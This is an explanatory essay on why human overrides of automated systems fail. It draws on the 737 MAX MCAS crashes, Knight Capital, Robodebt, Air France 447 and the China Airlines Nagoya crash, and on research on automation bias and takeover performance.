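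Boeing's assumption about the crew determined how many sensors MCAS needed. Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours and does not require a detailed study of what one failed part could do. A hazard in the next more severe category, "hazardous", may occur only once in 10 million flight hours, and in practice designers usually meet that limit by comparing two sensors. KNKT argues that false activation belonged in that category because crews had neither training nor guidance for it.

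The sensors rarely caused false alarms. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing counted 25 stall warnings on 737s, or about one per 10 million hours. Most were false alarms from these sensors. On the older models, a bad sensor gave the crew a false warning and some wrong instrument readings. On the MAX, the same fault also made the automation move the tail, so the pilots had to counter that movement as well as ignore the warning.

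Boeing had also removed the easiest correction. Pulling back on the column of a 737 normally interrupts any electric nose-down movement of the stabilizer. KNKT reports that Boeing had to disable this cut-off while MCAS was operating. This was probably because a pilot close to a stall is often pulling back, so the cut-off would have stopped MCAS exactly when Boeing wanted it to work. As a result, instinctively pulling back still stopped electric nose-down trim from other causes, but not from MCAS.

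In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS at low speed and proposed removing it from the pilots' manual. Boeing argued that the software ran in the background, that crews should never encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures already covered a failure. The FAA agreed, and nobody formally recorded the reasons. JATR found that the FAA staff who assessed pilot training did not fully know what MCAS did, partly because Boeing had scattered the description across many documents. The FAA had also handed the safety documents on MCAS to a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that supervised the unit had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. JATR believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

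### The three-second pilot

Boeing's analysis assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within about three seconds. JATR traced the number to FAA guidance for test flights, under which test pilots wait three seconds after recognising a fault before they correct it. Recognising the fault is usually assumed to take one more second. Manufacturers had used this instruction to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could overcome.

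JATR could find no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second figure dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer to respond than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

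The Lion Air captain responded to the first MCAS activation in less than two seconds, but he pulled the column back, which was the wrong response for this design. The cut-off was disabled, so the stabilizer kept moving for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. At the second activation he took eight seconds to use them. A full 2.5-degree command lasts just over nine seconds at 0.27 degrees a second, so MCAS had time to carry out nearly all of it. KNKT considers the delay understandable because the pilots felt a heavy column, and pulling is the natural reaction.

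Boeing's simulator tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. The testers moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding the computer a false angle, so the test pilots felt the nose drop without the other effects of a bad sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's column shake noisily to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. KNKT says the tests also never covered the 2.5-degree limit at low speed, although Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated the extended version in the simulator and found no reason to change its category.

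### Two Lion Air crews and one bad sensor

The Lion Air aircraft had been showing faults on the captain's speed and altitude displays since 26 October 2018. Two days later, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. Boeing and the NTSB later installed a deliberately misaligned sensor on another aircraft, and the standard installation test caught it. The Denpasar engineer had not recorded the test values, and the photographs supplied as proof showed a different aircraft, so KNKT could not establish whether the test had succeeded.

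That night the aircraft flew to Jakarta as flight 043. The captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer, and when his column began to shake at take-off he compared the displays, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, called out that the aircraft was diving. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to recognise what was happening. The captain then set two switches to "cut-out", which disconnects the stabilizer's electric motor. When he turned the motor back on to check, the nose-down movement returned, so he cut it out again. The crew trimmed with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) describes the third pilot's help as apparently crucial.

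This crew could have prevented the accident that followed. KNKT calls it highly unusual that they flew on to Jakarta with the column still shaking. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but left out the shaking column, the nose-down movements and the cut-out switches, which somebody had returned to normal after landing. The engineer in Jakarta followed a procedure for the altitude alert but omitted a leak test, and released the aircraft. Even the complete procedure would not have found a misaligned sensor. An alert for disagreeing sensors would have pointed to it, but because of a software error that alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The captain also filed an electronic safety report, which the safety department acknowledged at about 8:30 the next morning, some two hours after the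 aircraft had crashed.

The crew of the last flight, 610, did not discuss the log entries before take-off. During the flight they extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, though they had no way of knowing that. The captain then held the aircraft up for several minutes by trimming against each MCAS activation. There were more than 20 activations in the final six minutes. Meanwhile the first officer was looking for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. He should have known its first steps by heart, and his training records already noted problems with checklists and with handling the aircraft.

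The captain then handed over control without telling the first officer that he had been continually trimming nose-up. One activation took the trim indicator from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. After several more activations, he was pulling with 103 pounds (46 kilograms) of force. The design rules allow a required force of no more than 75 pounds, even briefly. The aircraft dived into the sea.

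KNKT rightly treats these mistakes as causes alongside the design. A captain who explains what he is doing with the controls gives his colleague a better chance of handling the trouble, whatever its cause. But the design depended on an ordinary crew identifying the fault and fully restoring the trim every time, and that assumption failed. Flight 043 is strong evidence that a working override changes the outcome, because it was the same aircraft with the same fault, and its crew switched off the motor and landed safely. An override that worked when the pilots pulled the column would probably have saved flight 610 too, since its captain pulled within two seconds.

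### Why the switches did not save the Ethiopian crew

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add the effects of a false sensor reading to the flight manual. The new text told pilots to set the trim switches to cut-out and leave them there for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. By the NTSB's account, which relies on the preliminary investigation, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds once the flaps were up, and the captain reversed only part of that movement with the trim. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. He countered all of the second command, but part of the first was still in effect when the crew set the switches to cut-out.

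The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, because both used the same motor. Only the hand wheel was left, and JATR explains that the force needed to turn it rises with speed and with the size of the trim error. The engines had stayed close to take-off power, so the aircraft was flying fast, and the crew could not trim by hand. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the wheel's resistance, and pilot training did not explain how that resistance changed with speed.

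The pilots kept pulling on the column to hold the aircraft up. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests somebody had turned the motor back on to help with the trim. Five seconds later, MCAS commanded nose-down again and the aircraft pitched into its final dive.

The switches could have worked if the crew had used electric trim to remove the whole error before cutting the motor. JATR wants the procedure to emphasise this order. In its interim fix, the FAA assumed that a pilot who knew about the fault and used the right switch would be safe, but it did not account for the state of the aircraft when the pilot reached for the switch.

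Investigators still disagree about how much weight the crew's actions deserve. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), identifies the repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The bureau did not include the American comments on its draft, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The NTSB objected that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to human performance, and it later published further comments (NTSB, 2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved thought the pilots' performance had played a greater role than the design.

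A crew who slowed down and trimmed fully would probably have kept control. But Boeing's classification relied on crews almost certainly recovering, and of the three crews known from these investigations to have faced the fault, only one did.

### What the redesign changed

The FAA (2021) lists the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the new design. Boeing's announced changes address both issues and also change whose command prevails.

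| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| What can trigger it | One sensor | Both sensors, and only if they agree |
| After a false high reading | A new command five seconds after each trim input by the pilots | One command at most |
| Size of its commands | Up to 2.5 degrees each, with no limit on the total | Always small enough for the pilot to override with the column |
| What pilots know about it | Absent from manuals and training | Included in both |

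With the original software, pilots formally had final authority because they could always trim back or cut the motor. In practice, they had it only if they knew which control to use and used it fully, while the software could activate any number of times. In the redesign, pilots can override the software by pulling the column, even if they have no idea what is happening. This demands much less of them than diagnosing a fault in three seconds.

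Boeing could also let the software turn itself off when its sensors disagree, because flying without MCAS is not very dangerous. JATR's members flew high-speed turns without it in a simulator and noted no unsafe conditions, though their session was short. Boeing's own requirements classed the loss of MCAS as a "minor" failure. Yet the original design gave MCAS no way to turn itself off.

### Brakes that would not open at Warsaw

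Unlike MCAS, which acted when the pilots needed it to stop, the software on Lufthansa flight 2904 did not act when the pilots needed it to. The flight, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The crew expected a crosswind and gusts, so they came in about 20 knots faster than usual with the right wing low. But the wind had shifted to a tailwind, and the runway was covered in water. The right wheels touched down first, and the left wheels followed about nine seconds and 750 metres later.

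After landing on a wet runway, the pilots commanded the two systems that slow an airliner at high speed: spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce its lift, and reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. A lockout held both back. The reversers could open only with at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear leg. The spoilers needed either that weight or wheels spinning at 72 knots or more, but the wheels were sliding on the water. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the bad weather and cited the braking logic as a contributing circumstance.

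Airbus's designers had assumed that an aircraft on the ground would always have weight on both main landing gear legs or spinning wheels. An override would probably have helped, since nine seconds of spoilers and reverse thrust at that speed would have shortened the landing roll considerably. Whether pilots should have one is a harder question, because a reverser that opens in flight can be catastrophic. In 1991 one opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Airbus kept the lockout but reduced the weight needed to release it, so the system detected landings more reliably but pilots still could not override it.

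### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders in American shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router malfunctioned as the market opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in an October 2013 order against the company.

A technician installing Knight's new router code on eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the software flag that had once switched it on. Seven servers handled orders with that flag correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled a customer's request. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count without testing Power Peg again, so the server kept sending orders.

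While handling only 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with several billion dollars' worth of positions it had not meant to take, and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had the access to shut the router down, but no procedure required it, and they tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The reused flag then set off Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

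Knight had assumed that its engineers could find a fault before it did serious damage. This is the case where a person with working authority would most clearly have changed the outcome. A trading firm has an obvious safe state, which is to send no more orders. Stopping the router for an hour would have lost Knight some business and annoyed some customers. Anyone with a tested off switch, permission to use it without a diagnosis, and a rule for when to use it could have ended the episode within minutes. A router that stopped itself once its trades passed a set total would have been better still, because some losses would have occurred before even a quick person could act.

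### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme did its damage over years, so there was time to intervene. The scheme looked for people who had received too much in welfare payments. Officials already compared the income that recipients reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When the two disagreed, a compliance officer would normally investigate and could require an employer to hand over payslips. From 2016, an online system instead sent the recipient a letter about the discrepancy and, without a satisfactory answer, calculated a debt automatically.

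It did this by spreading the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. The student's annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat the student as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while reporting nothing, and would demand money back.

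The scheme relied on income arriving evenly, which is least likely to be true of people who move on and off benefits. It also relied on recipients to correct any mistake, but many no longer had payslips from years before and some never received the letter. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

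An officer with the old powers and enough time would probably have caught a large share of the false debts by asking for payslips. But officers may not have been able to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts to be based on averaging, and the scheme went ahead without a change in the law. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, sent detailed warnings in 2017 to senior managers, who did not act on them. Members of the appeals tribunal began overturning individual debts that year, but the department did not appeal, and the rulings did not bind it in other cases.

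Officers required to apply the averaging rule would have produced many of the same debts, but more slowly. The fault lay in the rule, which the system applied to every case. The checks that the scheme removed could correct individual cases, but only ministers and senior officials had the authority to change the rule.

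## Why does a person with an override often fail to use it in time?

Two of the three 737 MAX crews and the engineers at Knight Capital had the means to stop the software but did not use them in time. Long before either case, psychologists doubted that people could reliably stop automated systems in time. The best-known statement of that doubt is a 1983 paper.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and flight decks, describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The designer also makes mistakes, and these cause trouble once the plant is running. As in any leftover allocation, the operator gets the remaining tasks, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

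People are bad at watching a process in which little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The company also installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more information, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company had considered inadequate.

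Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few actions, and the output changes smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may control the plant like a novice. If the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was wrong.

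The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm starts with almost no such knowledge. The job takes more skill than normal, because something has usually gone wrong.

The most reliable automation may therefore need the most spending on training, since its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

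In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. She thought the machine should shut the plant down itself where doing so is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Operators at one plant she knew of got their own practice by switching the process to manual at night when no managers were present.

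### Four steps to an intervention

To use an override successfully, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to step in, and operate the controls correctly. The chance of a rescue, *r* in the earlier formula, is the chance of getting through all four steps. Suppose an operator succeeds at each step nine times in ten. Then *r* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, so about a third of the rescues fail. Making one of the steps perfect only raises *r* to about 0.73. The steps also take time, so an operator who needs twenty seconds to complete all four correctly will still fail if the emergency lasts only ten.

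### Noticing

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a simple flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the share the routine caught stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

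After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching what it missed, which the researchers called complacency. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however the routine's reliability varied. This counts somewhat against Bainbridge's claim that attention itself gives out, though each session lasted only about as long as the limit she gave. The participants seem to have been choosing where to look. When someone has three tasks, it is sensible to neglect the one that never seems to change, but doing so makes them more likely to miss a change when it happens.

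Drivers choose in much the same way. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks with Pilot Assist, which steers within the lane and maintains the car's speed and following distance. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, describes another month-long study, which tracked how often 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot set off its reminders to pay attention.

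Knowing the system well does not prevent inattention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted missing motorway exits because he was busy with emails and calls. Paid test drivers get distracted too. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its backup driver had been watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

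### Understanding

A person who has noticed an alarm still has to work out what is happening. This takes *situation awareness*, which means knowing the current state of the process and where it is heading. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules, and the system then failed. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept made a large difference, and they did better at intermediate levels of automation than when the system did everything. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss of situation awareness to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out.

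In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and measured how closely people's results followed that order, using a correlation from −1 (exactly the reverse order) to +1 (exactly the same order).

| As automation increased | Average correlation | Experiments with data |
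|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation improved performance in normal operation but worsened recovery when the automation failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

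The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among the six experiments that made this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them measured that performance, so the figure is fragile. If it holds, it suggests a useful rule for designers, that a person who still chooses the action stays able to take over. The experiments also disagreed more than the averages in the table show. Several found no effect on situation awareness, and two found that it improved.

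### Deciding whose job it is

A person who is paying attention and understands the situation must still decide whether they or the automation should act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat behind the wheel of a car that followed another round a test track at 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

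In the first of the three experiments, the test car braked by itself, and the researchers gave the 30 drivers only a brief instruction to supervise. More than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, and they had much more help. The car reminded them when they looked away for too long. Sixteen had read a manual that stressed their responsibility. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which told them that the car would not detect objects on the road, and half of them were also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had the same training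 without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. They rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided a crash. Seeing the car make a mistake earlier in the drive did not remove this trust. The 16 drivers with the manual had seen the car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before, and five of them still hit the rubbish bag.

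A test track exaggerates some of this, because the drivers knew they were in an experiment, a safety driver sat in the car, and a rubbish bag is not very frightening. Two of the drivers who crashed had deliberately chosen not to intervene. But the researchers had warned them that the car might not stop, as plainly as any car company is likely to warn a customer, and half an hour of smooth driving outweighed the warning. In a follow-up with 54 of the participants, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) found three earlier patterns of driver behaviour associated with crashing, so a car might be able to spot a driver who is unlikely to step in.

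Later evidence supports this. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study with 40 drivers published in December 2025, drivers' trust fell after the automation failed and then recovered completely. Two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, resembled the Volvo test. In each, according to the NTSB, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. It also criticised a setting that lets drivers turn off Ford's automatic emergency braking while driving hands-free, which removes a second chance to stop if the driver does not react.

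### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system does or recommends, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues divide its effects into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, mentions an experiment in which students in a simulated emergency followed a robot away from the fire exits.

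An inattentive person has not seen the evidence, while a biased one has seen it but believes the machine instead. These problems need different remedies. An alarm that makes a driver look up will help with inattention, but it would not have helped the Volvo drivers who were already looking at the obstacle. To counter bias, people need a reason to doubt the machine at the right moment, or a design that makes it obvious that the machine is not going to act. Errors of omission are hard to classify because an investigator often can't tell whether the person failed to look or looked and felt reassured.

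Whole organisations can have the same bias. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software showed money missing from local branches. As a result, 736 of the people who ran the branches were wrongfully prosecuted, although a software error was far more likely than hundreds of them becoming thieves. No emergency rushed anyone, so a lack of time cannot fully explain automation bias. The volume of work can also wear down a person's judgement, as when employees have to review large amounts of work from AI agents.

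### Four minutes on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. This account follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight control system switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One pilot said within seconds that he had the controls, so the crew quickly noticed the handover.

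Nothing else was wrong with the aircraft, and the false readings lasted about a minute at most. If the pilots had kept the nose angle and thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would have carried on at about the same speed. The procedure for unreliable airspeed relied on this, since it told pilots to set a known nose angle and thrust. The crew saw that they had lost their speed readings, but neither pilot called for the procedure.

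Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the one at the controls kept pulling back for most of the descent. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and faced a situation even harder to understand than the one his colleagues had faced.

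The design of the warning made this worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Lowering the nose therefore appeared to cause the alarm, while the wrong action appeared to stop it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

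Bainbridge's argument fits the accident closely. The automation had flown almost all of the cruise on the pilots' earlier flights, and Air France had not trained either co-pilot to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. They had to take over when the aircraft's instruments were least reliable.

But the handover did not make the crash inevitable. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings in the cruise. All of those crews kept control, though several did not identify the fault correctly. Most did not need to identify it, because small, gentle corrections are enough until the readings return. In this emergency, a crew could handle the steps of understanding and deciding quite badly and still survive, as long as nobody made a large control movement.

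### When people take over well

Most of the Volvo drivers avoided the obstacle, many easily. People who take over well tend to have had some reason to expect they might need to. In *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers monitored the car more closely and took over more often when the drive was riskier. In the 1993 experiment, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. But a designer can hardly make a system less reliable to keep its supervisor attentive, and Bainbridge warned that if engineers faked failures, operators would stop trusting the system.

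A better option is to give some work back to the operator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested *adaptive allocation*, in which a task moves between the person and the machine. Monitoring improved whether the changes were based on a model of the operator or on the operator's measured performance. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control at some point in every shift, except that a computer chooses when.

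Carmakers can also keep the driver involved all the time. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of partly automated cars. The Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stopped steering. Drivers have an incentive to leave the wheel alone if steering switches off the assistance. The survey relies on what owners say they do, so it is weaker evidence than recordings of their driving.

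Good takeover times in tests can mislead designers. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes 2025 tests in real cars with drivers who were young, experienced and attentive throughout, and says their times should count as short reference values. Studies also disagree on whether partial automation makes drivers worse supervisors. According to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), some earlier studies reported poor levels of mental workload, while others reported levels similar to those in manual driving.

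### Do the experiments apply to professionals?

Most participants in the 2014 analysis were students doing a task they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of its 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those four tested military personnel on work outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately and found little evidence that more automation harms professionals.

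Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with a computer that did progressively more of the work. The lumberjack effect predicts that situation awareness falls as automation increases, but the crews' awareness rose. They were no worse at dealing with failures, and their workload did not change as predicted.

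Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the failure in the experiment was a plant valve that did not close, while the computer that helped operators follow procedures kept working. An operator with a more capable assistant might well handle a broken valve better, but that does not show what happens when the assistant breaks. They also objected that the researchers had measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison. The operators' ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

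Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, acknowledge that those ratings support the lumberjack effect. They contrast the ratings with a 2009 simulator study in which automation took a whole plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when it failed. Experts searched the recordings for moments when crews had lost track of what was happening and identified 17 probable cases, but on closer examination they did not find the expected decline in performance. The study partly answers the objection about the valve, since the operators did have to support failing automation. But it was exploratory, and it varied several other things at once, such as staffing and displays.

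The objection about the valve is the most damaging to the 2020 experiment, whose results don't show designers what to expect when the automation itself goes wrong. But the objection adds no evidence that the lumberjack effect holds for professionals. Nuclear crews train regularly on simulators, work in teams, and often have minutes to think, so they may well do better than a student alone at a screen. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question remains open.

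Accident records cannot settle why people often fail to use an override in time, because they mostly leave out the crews who coped. Surveys of working professionals help a little. In August 2026, Cindy Hendrikse, who worked in air traffic services in Johannesburg, described on allAfrica what air traffic controllers from several countries had told her for her doctoral research. They reported complacency, fading manual skills, and a heavier workload when automation failed. They also reported using unofficial workarounds to get around their systems' limits, some of which had led to aircraft flying too close together. These are the controllers' own accounts, not measurements of their performance, and controllers may be no better able than researchers to predict how they would cope with a failure they have never had.

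## What goes wrong when a person and a machine both have control?

When a person steps in, the automation may keep working against them. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 pushed the nose of his Airbus A300 down for about half a minute while the autopilot worked to raise it. The aircraft then stalled and crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

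Sharing control, with the person and the machine acting at once, goes wrong if they are working towards different results. Trading control, with the two taking turns, goes wrong if the one taking over lacks information about what the other was doing, or if nobody has decided when to switch.

### Two goals for one aircraft at Nagoya

The first officer was flying down to the runway by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese account, attributes this partly to the lever's design, because a pilot can trigger it while moving the throttles normally. Both pilots still meant to land, and the captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it. The times below come from the commission's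 reading of the flight recorders.

| Local time and height | What the pilots did | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05, 1,070 feet | Triggered the go-around lever | Added thrust, so the aircraft levelled off |
| 20:14:18, 1,040 feet | Switched on both autopilots and pushed the column to get back down to the landing path | Began a go-around, tilting the stabilizer nose-up from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees in about 18 seconds |
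| About 20:14:48 | Disconnected the autopilots | Left the stabilizer at 12.3 degrees, close to its limit |
| Shortly before 20:15:02 | Kept pushing as the aircraft slowed | Added thrust to prevent a stall, which pushed the nose up further |
| 20:15:02, 510 feet | The captain took over and pushed the column almost to its limit | |
| 20:15:11 | The captain gave up the landing and added thrust | |
| 20:15:31, 1,730 feet | Could not stop the climb; the aircraft stalled and dived | |
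| 20:15:45 | The aircraft hit the ground | |

An autopilot works by feedback, comparing the aircraft's path with its target path and moving the controls to close any gap, whatever the cause. Inagaki points out that for a computer flying a go-around, the first officer's push was a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and the computer cancelled it with more nose-up stabilizer. The first officer was also correcting a gap, pushing harder because the aircraft would not descend. When two feedback loops aim at different paths, at least one always has a gap left to close, so the corrections grow until one side runs out of movement. The A300's stabilizer has about three times the area of its elevator, so it overpowered the pilots' inputs, as the stabilizer on the 737 MAX did a quarter of a century later.

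The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* explains why pushing did not switch the autopilot off. In most modes, a force of 15 kilograms on the column disconnected it. In landing and go-around modes, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's command to the elevator, but the autopilot kept moving the stabilizer. Airbus meant this override to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot, and assumed that nobody would push against a working one for long. The first officer would have had control if pushing had disconnected the autopilot, and a column that refused to move would at least have shown him that he did not have it.

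The crew also had little chance of noticing the stabilizer's movement. The cockpit was dark, the stabilizer's position indicators were outside the pilots' view as they looked ahead, and the sound that normally accompanied its movement was off because the autopilot was on. The autopilot also disabled the trim switches, so they did nothing when the first officer tried them. He had to select another mode to leave go-around mode, but landing mode, the obvious choice for someone trying to land, did not cancel it.

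The crew made serious mistakes. The captain warned the first officer twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and the manual told pilots to disconnect an autopilot that behaved oddly. But other crews had already made the same mistake in 1985, 1989 and 1991, so it was probably an easy one to make. In the 1991 case, near Moscow, the nose of an Airbus A310 rose to about 88 degrees and its speed fell to 30 knots, and the crew recovered only after the fourth steep climb.

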